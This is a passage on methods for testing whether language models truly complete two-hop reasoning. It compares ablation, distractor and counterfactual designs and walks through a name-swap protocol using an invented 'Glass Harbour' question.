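| Design | Condition | What a drop proves | What no drop proves | Main confound |
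|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage removal | One hop's passage is missing | The model's answers depended on that passage | The model can answer without it, by a shortcut or from memory | A model may refuse because the input looks incomplete |
| Added distractors | Misleading passages replace harmless ones | The new passages interfere with the model's answers | Only that these distractors did little net harm | Remembered answers, changes in length or position, or a second valid answer |
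| Counterfactual text | Invented facts replace real ones | The original score depended partly on memory, or memory now interferes | The model can take the needed facts from the text, but may still skip a hop | Rewriting can make a question harder or easier |
| Sub-questions | The model answers the full question, not one hop at a time | Knowing the parts isn't enough for this model | The model handles both equally well, but may use shortcuts | Different wording and scoring |
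| Step annotation | The steps must be right as well as the answer | Some right answers come with faulty written steps | The written steps fit the answers, but may not have produced them | People and judges disagree about what counts as a hop |
| Forced continuation | The agent answers at its first stop, not after more searching | The agent could have gained by continuing | More searching didn't help, perhaps because the evidence was out of reach | An instruction to continue hints that the first answer was wrong |

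Removing the first passage should lower the score of a model that follows the chain, but adding a distractor should not. A model that scores high in both tests may have memorized the answers, and would then seem robust to distractors because it isn't using the passages.

Invented facts remove that explanation, but it matters whether the model learns them through fine-tuning or reads them in the prompt. The fine-tuned models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A failure on two invented facts therefore doesn't prove that a model can't combine facts at all. Putting the invented facts in the prompt avoids this problem, though the test then also measures how well the model reads the prompt.

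An annotator may find every written hop in the right order, but the model could have settled on its answer before writing them. One way to test whether the written steps affect the answer is to change one intermediate answer, let the model continue, and see whether the later steps change. If the final answer stays the same, the written hop probably didn't determine it.

### A minimal protocol

One question with invented facts is enough to show how these tests fit together. The question is "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Glass Harbour*?" The bridge entity and the answer are both people, so a model can't reject the bridge entity merely because it is the wrong type. The input has ten passages of similar length, including these five:

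| Purpose | What the passage states |
|---|---|
| Gold, first hop | Ilse Marrow performed *Glass Harbour* |
| Gold, second hop | Ilse Marrow married Tomas Reyle |
| False chain, first hop | Nora Vance wrote *Glass Harbour* |
| False chain, second hop | Nora Vance married Peter Lund |
| Lexical distractor | The performer of *Copper Lantern* is the spouse of Edda Quill |

The other five passages mention neither the song nor any marriage. The lexical distractor contains the words "performer" and "spouse", while the passage with the answer contains neither.

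The test then has four steps:

1. Ask "Who performed *Glass Harbour*?" and "Who is Ilse Marrow's spouse?" in several wordings, with all ten passages. Ask the same about Nora Vance's spouse, who is the answer in step 3. If the model can't answer these consistently, record a failure to find or read the evidence and go no further.
2. Ask the full question and record the answer.
3. Swap the names "Ilse Marrow" and "Nora Vance" in the two passages about *Glass Harbour*, and ask again in a new session. Vance is now the performer, so the right answer is Peter Lund. The length, the wording and the position of every passage are otherwise the same.
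4. Run the follow-up checks described below on the answers that need them.

The pair of answers separates most of the failures:

| Original answer | Answer after the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas Reyle | Peter Lund | The model completed both hops |
| Tomas Reyle | Tomas Reyle | Shortcut, with a right answer the first time |
| Peter Lund | Tomas Reyle | False chain: the model followed the writer, not the performer |
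| Peter Lund | Peter Lund | Shortcut, with a wrong answer the first time |
| Ilse Marrow | Nora Vance | Premature answer: the model stopped at the bridge entity |
| Edda Quill | Edda Quill | Probably the lexical distractor |

A model that answers "Nora Vance" and then "Ilse Marrow" has made two mistakes. It confused the writer with the performer, and it stopped one hop early. A single score would count this as one wrong answer.

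If the model answers "Edda Quill", the experimenter needs a follow-up test, because the model might have chosen that name for a reason other than the shared words, such as the position of her passage. The experimenter can reword the passage as "Edda Quill's husband sang *Copper Lantern*", which keeps the fact but removes "performer" and "spouse". If the model now answers "Tomas Reyle", the shared words probably caused the first answer. If it still answers "Edda Quill", the experimenter can move the passage to test the effect of position.

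To test for premature answers, the experimenter asks the model to check that it has resolved every part of the question, then answer again. The experimenter also has to do this after right answers, because the request may prompt a model to change any answer. If the model changes "Ilse Marrow" to "Tomas Reyle" and keeps most of its right answers, it could have finished the chain but stopped too soon. If it repeats "Ilse Marrow", it may have misread the question as asking for the performer. With a search agent, the experimenter can instead withhold the passage on Marrow's marriage until a second search, and see whether the agent makes one.

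One question can't establish a rate, because a model might produce any of these pairs by luck. A model that picked at random among the three spouses each time would appear to complete both hops on one question in nine, and to follow the false chain equally often. Over 300 such questions, it would produce each result about 33 times, so only a count well above 33 would be evidence that a model was following the corresponding chain.
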